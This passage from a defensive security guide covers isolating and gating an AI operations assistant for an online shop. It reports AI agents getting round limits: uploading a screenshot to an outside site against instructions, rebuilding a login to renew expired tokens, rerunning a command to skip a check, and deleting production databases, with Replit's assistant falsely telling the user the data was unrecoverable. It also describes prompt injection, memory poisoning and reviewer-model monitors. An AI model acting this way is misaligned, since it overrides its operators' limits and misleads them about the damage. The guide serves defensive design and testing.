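| Provider's service | Whatever the customer connects, and often the internet | The provider | The provider |

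In all three cases, the text that the assistant reads also goes to whoever runs the model, unless the company runs a model itself.

For a company of the shop's size, a provider's service is usually the better choice for operations, because a small team is unlikely to build stronger isolation than a large cloud company. A company with its own platform engineers, or with records that must stay on its network, has more reason to run its own cluster.

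### Containers, small virtual machines and allowlists

A container gives a program its own view of the files and other programs on a machine. An assistant in a container can't read a token stored outside it, unless someone has shared the folder that holds the token. All the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may escape its container and reach everything else on the machine.

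A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it. To escape, a program has to find a flaw in the virtualisation layer, which offers far less to attack than a full kernel. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers for Azure SRE Agent for this reason, and says they still start fast enough for interactive use.

Neither one limits network traffic unless someone adds a rule. In one of Microsoft's tests, the assistant had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for viewing images. It found a free text-recognition website, uploaded the screenshot, and read the text the site returned. Its instructions prohibited the upload, but the network didn't block it. No attacker was involved, and a screenshot from a real alert might have contained customers' data.

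An outbound allowlist would have blocked the upload. It lists the network addresses that a program may contact, and a proxy or firewall outside the program's control refuses everything else. However, it does not stop the assistant from sending data to an approved site. If the shop allows all of GitHub so that its assistant can fetch code, the assistant can also post customers' addresses on a public GitHub page. The attack on Claude Cowork sent data to an approved service using the attacker's own key.

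A stricter proxy can check the account and repository in each request as well as the domain. It also has to reject any request that carries a key the shop didn't issue; otherwise an attacker can repeat the Cowork method.

| Measure | What it stops | What passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Access to files and programs outside it | Attacks on the shared kernel; all network traffic |
| MicroVM | The same, plus most attacks through the kernel | All network traffic |
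| Outbound allowlist | Contact with unapproved sites | Data sent to an approved site; hostile text fetched from one |

None of these measures blocks a harmful request that goes to an approved address with a valid credential, such as a restart prompted by a log line that an attacker planted.

### Microsoft's design for Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026, Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, described how the company had rebuilt Azure SRE Agent. In the first version, one machine held the credentials and ran the tools, any code the model wrote, and the program that controlled the assistant. During an early test, the assistant's short-lived GitHub token expired. The assistant read the controlling program's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in a file for later use.

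Another check inside that program would not have solved the problem, because the assistant could read the check and perhaps alter it. Microsoft's published architecture therefore divides the service into four parts. A reasoning engine calls the model and selects tools. A microVM, one per assistant, runs commands, model-written code and some tool servers. An identity service holds the credentials, and a network proxy handles outbound requests.

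Suppose the shop's assistant wants to upload a proposed fix to GitHub. By Microsoft's account, the credential never enters the microVM:

1. The reasoning engine sends the request to the microVM through a narrow interface.
2. The ordinary git program in the microVM asks for a login. It receives a placeholder, which is useless anywhere else.
3. Git sends its request, with the placeholder, to the proxy.
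4. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this tool call, this repository and this operation, and that nothing has used it before.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

This is a credential broker that works with unmodified tools. It protects against the misuse of a stolen GitHub token, which an allowlist can't do because the thief would use the token at GitHub itself, and the assistant has to be able to reach GitHub.

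The design protects the credentials the assistant uses, but not the secrets it reads. Microsoft's assistant once found a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its investigation report and stored it in its memory, alongside a reminder not to use it. As of August, Microsoft was internally testing software that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it.

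Sazabi's *Agent security* describes a different approach, in which the company creates an isolated environment for each conversation and destroys it afterwards. That leaves less for a later intruder to find, but hostile code could steal the credentials that the environment holds while it runs. In November, Microsoft previewed short, read-only sessions that combine parts of both approaches. The user's Azure credentials stay in the browser, and Microsoft deletes the environment when the session ends.

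Separate microVMs also don't separate the tasks within one assistant. msandbu (2026) notes in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* that an assistant's sub-agents all share its identity. To keep testing apart from production, the shop should create two assistants with separate permissions.

### Where Microsoft's documents disagree

These are Microsoft's own descriptions, and they conflict on whether outbound traffic is blocked by default. Mehta writes that the microVM's outbound traffic is "default-deny". But Microsoft's *Network Controls* lists three network modes, and the default, Unrestricted, lets the assistant reach any internet address. The same page recommends that mode only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. A customer who keeps the default may have nothing to stop another upload like that of the screenshot.

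The documents also differ on what carries over from one tool call to the next. The architecture page describes a fresh process for each call, which can't access an earlier call's environment. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, files and environment persist between calls in the same conversation. In that case, a password that one command writes to a file would still be there for the next command.

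The architecture page's claim that the design makes credential theft "structurally impossible" is too strong. The page says both that the identity service issues a token to the tool process and that tool code never handles tokens. Mehta's placeholders would resolve this contradiction, but a customer should ask which description matches the service it is buying.

The shop should at least switch to Limited mode, which applies an allowlist. The strictest mode, generally available since August, sends the microVM's traffic through the customer's own virtual network and firewall, but some of the assistant's traffic can still bypass them. Microsoft's *Network Requirements* explains that the reasoning engine makes some calls itself, including those from built-in Azure tools and web-based tool servers, and these still leave from Microsoft's addresses. If the customer also chooses to let traffic to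 code repositories and package registries bypass its network, its firewall can't inspect that traffic.

Okta blocked the use of a stolen Drift token by accepting connections only from approved IP addresses, but this is harder to do with Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft shows each customer the assistant's outbound addresses but warns that they can change. The only label customers can use in a firewall rule instead covers all Azure traffic from a region, including traffic from other Azure customers.

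Limits on the environment can also spoil an investigation. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the standard workspace has 40 GiB of disk space and no automatic cleanup. When the disk fills up, some tools can't start, and the assistant may finish without them and not mention it. Microsoft tells customers to repeat those investigations and disregard the earlier conclusions. The shop should set an alert for low disk space, because an engineer might otherwise act on a diagnosis based on incomplete evidence.

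### CVE-2026-32173

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw that let people in other organisations watch an Azure SRE Agent at work. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-32173, has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave discovered it, and Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) summarises his findings.

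The service streamed each assistant's activity through a hub, which accepted tokens from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system. Each organisation has its own section of Entra, called a tenant, and Microsoft had set the service to accept sign-ins from every tenant. The hub checked that a token was valid and intended for this service, but it did not check whether the token's holder belonged to the organisation that owned the assistant. It then sent every event to everyone connected.

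An eavesdropper needed an account in any tenant, about 15 lines of code, and the assistant's web address, which Enclave found easy to predict. The eavesdropper could then see engineers' questions, the model's reasoning, and every command with its output. When Enclave watched its own test assistant, the output included deployment credentials for live web applications.

Five months earlier, Microsoft's security team had described wrongly accepting sign-ins from any tenant as one of the most common problems it had found over the past year. It recommended checking the tenant named in each token against a list of approved tenants. For the shop's assistant, that list would contain only the shop's own tenant.

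That check would have kept strangers out, but any of the shop's employees could still have watched the stream. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told Network World that a service must also check whether the caller is allowed to use that particular assistant and see that conversation.

Isolating the execution environment would not have prevented the eavesdropping. If the assistant lists checkout's settings from inside a perfectly sealed microVM and one of them is a password, the microVM still has to return the output to the reasoning engine, which sends it to the hub, where the stranger reads it. The broker design wouldn't help, because the password arrived as data. An outbound allowlist wouldn't help either, because the stranger connects to Microsoft's hub and the assistant never contacts the stranger.

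Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft may have logs that support this, but the advisory doesn't give the basis for the claim. Tsarimi says customers couldn't detect an eavesdropper or work out afterwards what one had seen.

The severity score may also lead customers to underestimate the danger, because it reflects a loss of confidentiality but no direct ability to change anything. Someone who copies a deployment credential from the stream may still be able to use it to change a live application.

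### CVE-2026-62830 and the limits of patching

The second flaw, CVE-2026-62830, followed on 6 August with a score of 9.9. The public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), describes a missing authorisation check that could let an attacker with low-level access use the network to gain greater permissions. The score reflects high potential damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, including in systems beyond the faulty component.

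The record doesn't identify the flawed component. Callahan (2026), in *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, blames the step in which the assistant acts with a user's permissions, but the record doesn't confirm this. We therefore can't tell whether better isolation would have limited the damage.

A third flaw appeared on 8 October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) gives it a score of 9.6 and classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests. Again, a user with low-level access could gain more access.

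Three serious flaws in just over six months is a poor record, but it doesn't show that competing services are safer. Microsoft publishes notices for flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. A provider with no published flaws may have found none, or may not announce the ones it finds.

Customers couldn't patch any of these flaws because the affected software runs only on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft fixed the flaws there, which protected every customer at once, including those who would have been slow to update. But customers had to rely on Microsoft to find the problem, fix it and tell them.

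Users don't need to do anything to repair the first flaw, as Microsoft's advisory states, but they do need to act on any secrets that had already leaked. Enclave advises organisations that used the service during its preview, which ended on 10 March, to treat that period as potentially exposed and review any credentials that passed through the assistant. Replacing those credentials is safest, because the shop can't establish who was listening.

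Attackers do exploit flaws in cloud services. In November, *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attackers had used a flaw in a different Microsoft service, Azure API Management, to target secrets at companies including Equinor.

### Protecting the control plane and the transcripts

The control plane is the part of a service that checks sign-ins, stores settings and directs the assistant. Anyone who takes it over may be able to use every permission the assistant has. If the assistant can roll back the shop's checkout, its control plane needs to be as well protected as the shop's deployment system, because an intruder could otherwise attack the control plane instead.

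The transcripts need similar protection, because an investigation gathers information an intruder would otherwise have to collect from many systems. Hagenah compares access to an assistant's activity to "watching a privileged operator think out loud". The shop should restrict transcripts to people who can already read the production systems they describe. A summary for the wider team can go in the ticket once someone has checked it for secrets.

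Old transcripts add to the risk. Azure SRE Agent keeps conversations, which may include excerpts from query results, until someone deletes them. Captured command output also stays on the workspace disk until the conversation is deleted. If the shop runs 1,000 investigations a year and one in twenty prints a secret, its transcripts will contain about 50 secrets after a year. Deleting conversations after 30 days would reduce that to about four at any time. Deletion makes past incidents harder to investigate, so the shop may prefer to move old transcripts to a more restricted store.

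Deleting a conversation may not delete everything the assistant saved from it. Microsoft's *Data Privacy and Residency* lists separate retention periods for memories, which last until a user removes them, and for lessons from past sessions, which last as long as the assistant itself. A password copied into either would remain after the conversation was deleted.

The model's provider also receives the text. msandbu notes that the location a customer selects for Azure SRE Agent doesn't determine where the model runs, and that customers can't send model traffic through their own gateway. The shop therefore can't add its own filter for secrets there. Microsoft's *Data privacy* warns that prompts and responses might go to the United States for processing if the shop selects Anthropic's models.

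The shop would have more control over all this if it ran the assistant in its own cluster. A stranger couldn't connect directly to a control plane that only the internal network can reach, even if it had the same flaw as Microsoft's hub. But the shop would have to find and repair such flaws itself.

### Questions for a provider

Before connecting an assistant to production, the shop should test a trial version that has only invented data and fake passwords. Most of the useful evidence comes from trying something that should fail and then finding the attempt in the logs. Microsoft's *Control egress* shows how to test network rules this way, by requesting outside sites from inside the environment and then reading the log of allowed and blocked hosts. For the sign-in tests, the shop should get the provider's permission and use only accounts it owns.

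The answers about outsiders' access and incident records matter most, because a customer can do little to make up for weaknesses there. If the provider can't supply good evidence on both, the shop should keep the assistant away from production credentials and from any logs likely to contain secrets.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can people outside our organisation, or staff without permission, see our assistant's activity? | Refusals when the shop tries from a second organisation's account and from an ordinary employee's account; an outside tester's report that covers live streams as well as stored transcripts |
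| Can the assistant read or alter the program that controls it? | A search from inside the execution environment that finds no control software, tokens or passwords |
| What can the assistant contact by default, and which traffic bypasses our rules? | The default setting in writing, a complete list of exceptions, and a blocked test request that appears in the log |
| Can the assistant get round a blocked action by using another tool? | Failed attempts at the same action through the command line, model-written code and each tool server; Microsoft recently had to close a gap of this kind |
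| Where do copies of our data go, and when do they disappear? | A fake password planted in a test log, and the provider's written account of every place that still holds it after the shop deletes the conversation |
| Which company runs the model, and in which country? | A contract that names both and requires notice before either changes |
| Could we find out who had watched or controlled our assistant? | Exported logs that show the shop's own test connections, including those that only read data, with the time, account and conversation |
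| How quickly would you tell us about a flaw? | Dates of discovery, repair and customer notice for past flaws, and a deadline in the contract |

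## Deciding which actions it may take without a person

An assistant in a well-isolated environment can still take the online shop offline by making a change it has permission to make. The shop therefore has to decide, for each kind of change, whether the assistant may make it alone, prepare it for a person to approve, or only recommend it.

### Autonomy levels as tools and gates

Bilal and colleagues define an autonomy level by the tools an assistant has and the checks it must pass, not by how capable its model is. Level *k* has three parts:

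*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ, *W*ₖ, *G*ₖ)

*R*ₖ is the set of tools that read, such as log queries. *W*ₖ is the set of tools that write, such as a restart function. *G*ₖ is the set of gates the assistant cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rules for gradual rollout. A higher level adds write tools and requires stronger gates.

Some write tools only propose a change, for example by drafting a configuration edit, while others execute it. The gates are essential once an assistant has any tool that executes changes. A fuller version of the scheme also lists the evidence an assistant must collect before it acts, its rollback and record-keeping duties, and its budgets for time, tool calls and risk. An assistant that exceeds a budget must stop and call a person.

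Each gate takes a proposed action and returns either "allow" or "deny". In one of the examples, a change must comply with policy, pass verification and have a low enough risk score:

Risk = *α* × Blast + *β* × Novelty + *γ* × (1 − Coverage)

Blast is how much the change could affect, Novelty is how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is how well existing tests exercise the parts it touches. Suppose the shop scores each from 0 to 1, gives weights of 0.5 to Blast, 0.2 to Novelty and 0.3 to 1 − Coverage, and sends any change with a total above 0.4 to a person. Restarting one of ten copies of the checkout service (Blast 0.1, Novelty 0, Coverage 1) scores 0.05, so the assistant can do it without a person. Adding a rule to the shop's main firewall (Blast 1, Novelty 0.5, Coverage 0.5) scores 0.75, so it goes to a person first.

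Bilal and colleagues offer the formula as a template, and each company has to choose and test its own weights. A weighted sum can also hide a serious danger. The shop's weights give a score of 0.35 to a familiar, well-tested change that could take down 70% of the site, so the change passes. The shop also needs absolute limits, such as never touching more than one copy in ten at once.

The published evidence is much stronger for reading and diagnosis than for execution. Six of the eight read-only systems in Bilal and colleagues' survey had evidence from production, but four of the five that could propose or make changes had run only in controlled tests. A good record in diagnosis is therefore not enough reason to let an assistant act. The gap doesn't prove that assistants execute changes badly, because the numbers are small and many companies never publish their systems.

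### Four actions at the online shop

The table fills in the scheme for four actions, assuming that a read-only trial has already shown the assistant to be useful.

| Action | Read tools | Write tools | Gates | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Health checks, number of running copies | Restart one copy of a listed service | Nine healthy copies remain; at most two restarts an hour | Carries it out |
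| Roll back a release | Release history, error rate for each version | Return a listed service to its previous release | Release is under a day old and contains no database change or security fix; small share of traffic first | Carries it out |
| Change a firewall rule | Current rules, records of blocked traffic | Draft a change | Software checks who could reach what; a person approves; the change reverses itself after ten minutes unless someone confirms it | Prepares it |
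| Delete a database | Size, last use, backup status | None | Two people carry it out with an account the assistant can't use | Recommends it |

The restart function handles one copy at a time because restarting every copy at once would cause an outage. An attacker who misled the assistant could cause two needless restarts an hour, but the other copies would keep serving customers. Meta's Rule of Two allows unattended changes like this only with a reliable means of validation, so the gate should use the servers' own health checks and ignore any text that visitors can write.

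A rollback is harder to reverse than it looks, because the new release may have changed the database structure in a way the older code can't handle. The gate can check for this only if developers label their releases accurately, and it should send the rollback of any unlabeled release to a person.

One wrong firewall rule could expose the payment database to the internet or lock the shop's engineers out of their servers. Network engineers can already check a change before applying it, using tools such as Batfish that model the network from its configuration files. Bilal and colleagues stress that the safety conditions must hold at every step of the rollout, because an intermediate configuration can be unsafe even when the final one is safe.

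The assistant has no function for deleting a database, so neither a planted log line nor a bad diagnosis can make it call one.

### Three deletions with no attacker

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding assistant from Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the assistant had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the assistant still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

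Replit had no barrier between the assistant's workspace and production. At the time, it used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The application was only a demo, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told customers that the company had started separating the databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. Developers now have to move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

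The second case is an outage in December 2025 at AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, make certain changes. In the version carried by WIXX, a US radio station, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

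Amazon disputes this and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions, and it denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

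The two explanations are compatible, since the role could have permitted a deletion that Kiro then chose. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did. Under either explanation, two safeguards were missing: a role without permission to delete the environment, and review by a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The third case is the deletion of the DataTalks.Club course platform on 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs it, gives a frank first-hand account as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists the resources it manages. The deletion happened in stages:

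1. Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the platform's existing infrastructure. The assistant advised keeping them separate, but sharing would save $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file behind. Terraform therefore found no existing resources and began creating duplicates. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He asked the assistant to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the assistant unpacked it. This replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production platform.
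4. The assistant announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. The explanation seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network and all the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. AWS found a copy on its side and restored it 24 hours later. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

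Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, which created the duplicates. The clean-up reached production because two safeguards were off. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete and wait for confirmation, but the command ran with automatic approval. The database also lacked deletion protection, a cloud setting that refuses deletion until someone turns it off. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, and he now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

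### Why a written instruction is not a gate

A simple test for a gate is whether the action could still happen if the model ignored its instructions. The freeze at Replit failed this test because it existed only as text in the model's input. PocketOS's rule against destructive commands also failed.

Instructions make harmful actions less common but don't rule them out. Shah found that most models almost never ran planted commands after being told not to carry out fixes. But if a model follows a rule 99.9% of the time and has 2,000 occasions to break it in a year, it will break it twice on average, and the chance of at least one violation is 86%. By contrast, a database will reject every delete request from an account that lacks permission to delete.

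Some real checks also fail the test because the assistant can switch them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, based on the company's internal incident log, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the assistant ran it again with an option that skips the check. Grigorev acknowledges that someone can remove deletion protection from the command line. The shop should reserve permission to remove protections for an account that the assistant can't use.

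For the same reason, Bilal and colleagues want a company to classify actions as low or high risk in its enforced policy rather than in the prompt. The prompt should still include the rules so that the assistant wastes less time on requests that a gate will block.

### Limiting what an action can do

A general shell lets an assistant run any command its credentials permit, while a narrow function does one job, such as restarting a service chosen from a list. Many teams try to get the protection of narrow functions by approving certain shell commands in advance, but these rules often allow much more than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a program, such as Python, that can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)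 gives the example of a request to run a Python set-up file. The command is short and familiar, but the file could contain any instructions.

Engineers have to write a separate narrow function for each repair, and a fault that needs any other repair has to wait for a person. The shop could start with the five repairs it makes most often.

A fixed list of actions can limit everything an assistant can do. In the remediation system that Koutidis and colleagues built for security alerts, the model can choose only from six actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. The model supplies the target, such as an address. Ordinary software then checks the target's format and writes the command, so planted text can't add a new command.

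In one test, three kinds of staged attack produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. For repeated password guessing, it proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, all correctly. For a malicious program, it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected the command. For a stolen account, it proposed four times to block an address when it should have proposed disabling the user. The system held all 41 actions for manual approval, so the test did not measure the effects of running them.

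The format check would not stop an attacker who got the model to name the address of the shop's payment provider. The address would be valid, and blocking it would stop all sales. To prevent this, the shop would need a list of addresses that the assistant may never block. The six actions are better suited to containing an intruder than to ending an outage, since they don't include rolling back a configuration or installing a fix.

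A dry run shows what a change would do without making it. It can block a harmful change only if something outside the model checks the result. For example, software could reject any Terraform plan that deletes a database, which would have saved DataTalks.Club's database without relying on Grigorev to notice the problem. The software must then apply the exact plan it checked, because a new plan might differ. Systems without a dry run are poor candidates for automatic changes.

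Rate limits contain the damage when an assistant repeats an error. Anthropic describes an assistant that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software, but a second model blocked the attempt. Even without that block, a limit of five pods every ten minutes would have spread the kills over nearly three days, and someone would surely have noticed. Koutidis and colleagues limit the number of actions in each cycle and make the system wait before repeating an action on the same target. Neither limit helps when a single request does all the damage, as happened at PocketOS.

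In a staged rollout, the system applies a change to a small share of traffic, watches the results, and reverses the change automatically if they get worse. This suits software releases, but a small company may have too little traffic for it to work quickly. Suppose the shop handles 600 checkouts an hour and sends 5% of them to the new version, where the change makes one in ten fail. After ten minutes, five customers have tried it, and there is a 59% chance that none has had a failure. After an hour, that chance is about 4%. An hour is a long wait during an outage, so the shop might send half its traffic to the new version when the old one is already failing badly. Staging doesn't help with a change that can't be divided, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

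Delayed deletion covers that case. The delete command makes the data unavailable but doesn't erase it for, say, seven days, and the assistant cannot shorten the wait. Railway's 48-hour period for undoing deletions works similarly. The service still goes down when the data becomes unavailable, but engineers can restore the service in minutes. The shop pays for a week's extra storage and needs a separate process for data it must erase promptly, for example at a customer's legal request.

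### How people handle approval requests

The usual safeguard for everything else is a person's approval. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to an earlier Anthropic figure, and 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they rejected 39% of the assistant's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to examine whole plans more closely.

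Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence, because everyone should have refused the command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. However, they were not working on their own systems, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. An engineer responsible for the shop's checkout would probably be more careful, though perhaps not when tired at night.

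Knowing about the risk doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, but awareness of incidents was not associated with more careful approval. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. For six of the seven types of action, developers on safety-critical systems reported approving without a close look more than others did.

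People also approve requests they can't properly judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with assistants and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

An assistant that asks a person to approve every action can be less safe than one that asks less often, because the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer, not by observing people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions in a session. If it asks about all of them, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second, the average is 11%. If it asks about only the 20 riskiest, which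 include nine-tenths of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among them, or about 15% of all dangerous actions. The second policy is better, but both let most dangerous actions through.

A planted diagnosis is even harder to catch than an obviously dangerous command, because the assistant may add true details to it, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. When engineers check those details and find them correct, they become more confident in the one false claim, the cause, and more likely to approve the action.

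The approval screen can reduce this danger. Bilal and colleagues recommend showing the exact change, its preconditions, the checks it has passed, the rollout and rollback plans, and links to the evidence. The shop should also mark any evidence that an outsider could have written and put the assistant's explanation last, so that the engineer can check whether anything else supports the diagnosis before reading a persuasive account of it.

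Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting works for slow tasks whose early steps show a problem. Grigorev noticed the duplicates and stopped Terraform from creating more, but didn't recognise the destroy command as dangerous.

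A second model can review actions without fatigue. Anthropic's auto mode uses one that receives the user's messages and the assistant's commands but not the assistant's reasoning, which might lead it to a bad decision. This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgment would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

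But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an assistant had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. The shop could use such a model to filter requests before they reach an engineer, while relying on permissions to block the worst actions.

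Nearly all this evidence comes from coding. Bilal and colleagues found no study devoted to how people supervise an operations assistant over a long period, so nobody knows how well on-call engineers would review an assistant's proposals after a year in which most were correct.

### When waiting does more harm than acting

Requiring approval prolongs outages. Customers can't buy anything while the assistant waits for an engineer to wake up, log in and read the evidence. If this takes ten minutes in each of the shop's 60 outages a year, it adds ten hours of downtime. For a fault that a one-minute restart would fix, the wait would account for most of the outage.

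Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong action does. Let *w* be the wait for approval, *e* the extra outage time if the action is wrong, and *p* the chance that it is wrong. Acting alone saves *w* when the assistant is right and adds *e* when it is wrong, so it shortens outages on average if:

*p* < *w* / (*w* + *e*)

With a ten-minute wait and some plausible guesses for *e*, the four actions come out very differently.

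| Action | Extra outage if wrong | Acting alone is better if wrong less than |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of a service | 2 minutes | 83% of the time |
| Roll back a recent release | 30 minutes | 25% of the time |
| Change a firewall rule | 4 hours | 4% of the time |
| Delete a database | 24 hours, as at DataTalks.Club | 0.7% of the time |

The calculation is biased towards waiting because it assumes that the engineer catches every mistake, but also towards acting because it counts only time and leaves out lost data and security breaches. It also treats *p* as fixed, although an attacker who plants a false diagnosis can push it close to 100%. Even the restart is worth automating only because the gates limit how often an attacker could trigger it.

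The case for letting the assistant act alone is strongest for restarting a service that stores no data of its own, moving traffic away from a failed copy, adding servers, and switching off a new feature. Bilal and colleagues also rate moving traffic between front-end servers that store no data as generally low-risk. They warn that changing which copy of a database accepts writes can disrupt the sequence or consistency of records. Reversing that change might not repair the data, and the shop might be left with two conflicting versions of the same customer order.

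Rolling back a release is a borderline case because the best assistant in Clark and colleagues' tests misdiagnosed slightly more faults than the 25% limit allows. A gate can make a wrong rollback less likely by permitting an automatic one only when errors began within minutes of the release and appear only on the new version. Ordinary software could check these conditions and trigger the rollback without a language model. The shop should prefer that because no visitor's text would be involved.

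### Raising and lowering the level

The shop should set a level for each action separately, because a hundred good restarts are no evidence about firewall rules. Before an action moves from "prepares it" to "carries it out", the shop should be able to show that:

- engineers have reversed the action successfully in production or a realistic copy, and know how long it took;
- the gates keep the damage tolerable even if the assistant chooses the worst target they allow;
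- the evidence that triggers the action includes something that outsiders can't write;
- the assistant's past proposals were right often enough.

The break-even rates in the table suggest how long a record the last condition requires. To be 95% confident that the error rate for rollbacks is below the break-even rate of 25%, the shop needs 11 correct proposals in a row. For firewall rules, which have a lower break-even rate, it needs 74, and a small shop might take years to collect them. Engineers have to judge whether each proposal was correct by what they later learned about the fault. Counting approvals would be misleading when people approve 97% of the proposals they see. The count should also start again when the company changes the model, because the old record describes a different system.

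Lowering a level should be quicker and need less evidence than raising it. Software can do it automatically when a gate's data is missing, when two automatic changes in a row have failed to help, or when metrics, logs and traces are inconsistent with each other. Bilal and colleagues propose treating such inconsistency as a sign of possible tampering, though consistent data can still be wrong. The shop might also suspend automatic rollbacks during its biggest sale of the year, when a mistake would affect far more customers.

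If the assistant tries to bypass a gate, it should lose permission to execute anything until an engineer has found out why, even if the attempt failed. Restoring or raising its permission level should require a person to approve a change to the policy file, and the assistant should have no write access to that file.

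## Testing the deployment before and after release

A quick test would have shown PocketOS that its domain token could delete a database, and would have shown the Nx contributor that the package installer was not applying its waiting period. The online shop should test its assistant in four stages: permissions, marker strings, injection attempts and planted faults. The first two should come first because they take little effort and produce fairly definite results.

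### Permission tests with the real credentials

An engineer tests the assistant's permissions by using its credentials, in the environment where it runs, to attempt operations that those credentials should not permit. The engineer leaves the model out of the test because the aim is to find out what could happen if it took the worst possible action. These tests should run in production because a copy of that environment may have different permissions.

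If a permission is wrong, the forbidden operation will succeed, so each test needs a target whose loss or exposure would do no harm. The engineers can create an empty database, a service with no users and a file containing a fake password, and give them the same access rules as the real ones.

| Attempt | What should refuse it |
|---|---|
| Delete the empty database | The database |
| Give the assistant's own identity a new role | The cloud account |
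| Open the file with the fake password | The operating system |
| Send data to an approved site with a key the shop didn't issue | The network proxy |
| Restart the unused service three times in an hour | The gate that limits restarts |
| Use one approval twice, or change the target after approval | The approval gate |

A refusal should count as a pass only if it also appears in the log. The engineers should also try a few permitted operations, because a broken credential that can't do anything would pass every test in the table.

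These results rarely vary by chance. A database that rejects a deletion today will reject it tomorrow unless someone changes its settings, so a script can repeat the tests every night and report any difference.

### Marker strings through every public input

AIOpsShield uses marker strings to find the fields that outsiders can write to. The same strings can also show which text still reaches the model once all the filters are in place.

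The engineers submit a different harmless string through each public input, such as the search box, the login form, a ticket and the name of an uploaded file. They then ask the assistant to investigate something that should lead it to the records containing these strings, and they search the saved model input for each string. If a string is missing, they need to check that the assistant retrieved the record, because otherwise the filter may have had nothing to remove.

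They should search for the strings again a week later, including in staff chat and any notes the assistant keeps between sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which a web assistant read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory, and recalled them later on other websites. If a string turns up somewhere unexpected, the shop's map is missing a path.

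### Injection tests in a sealed copy

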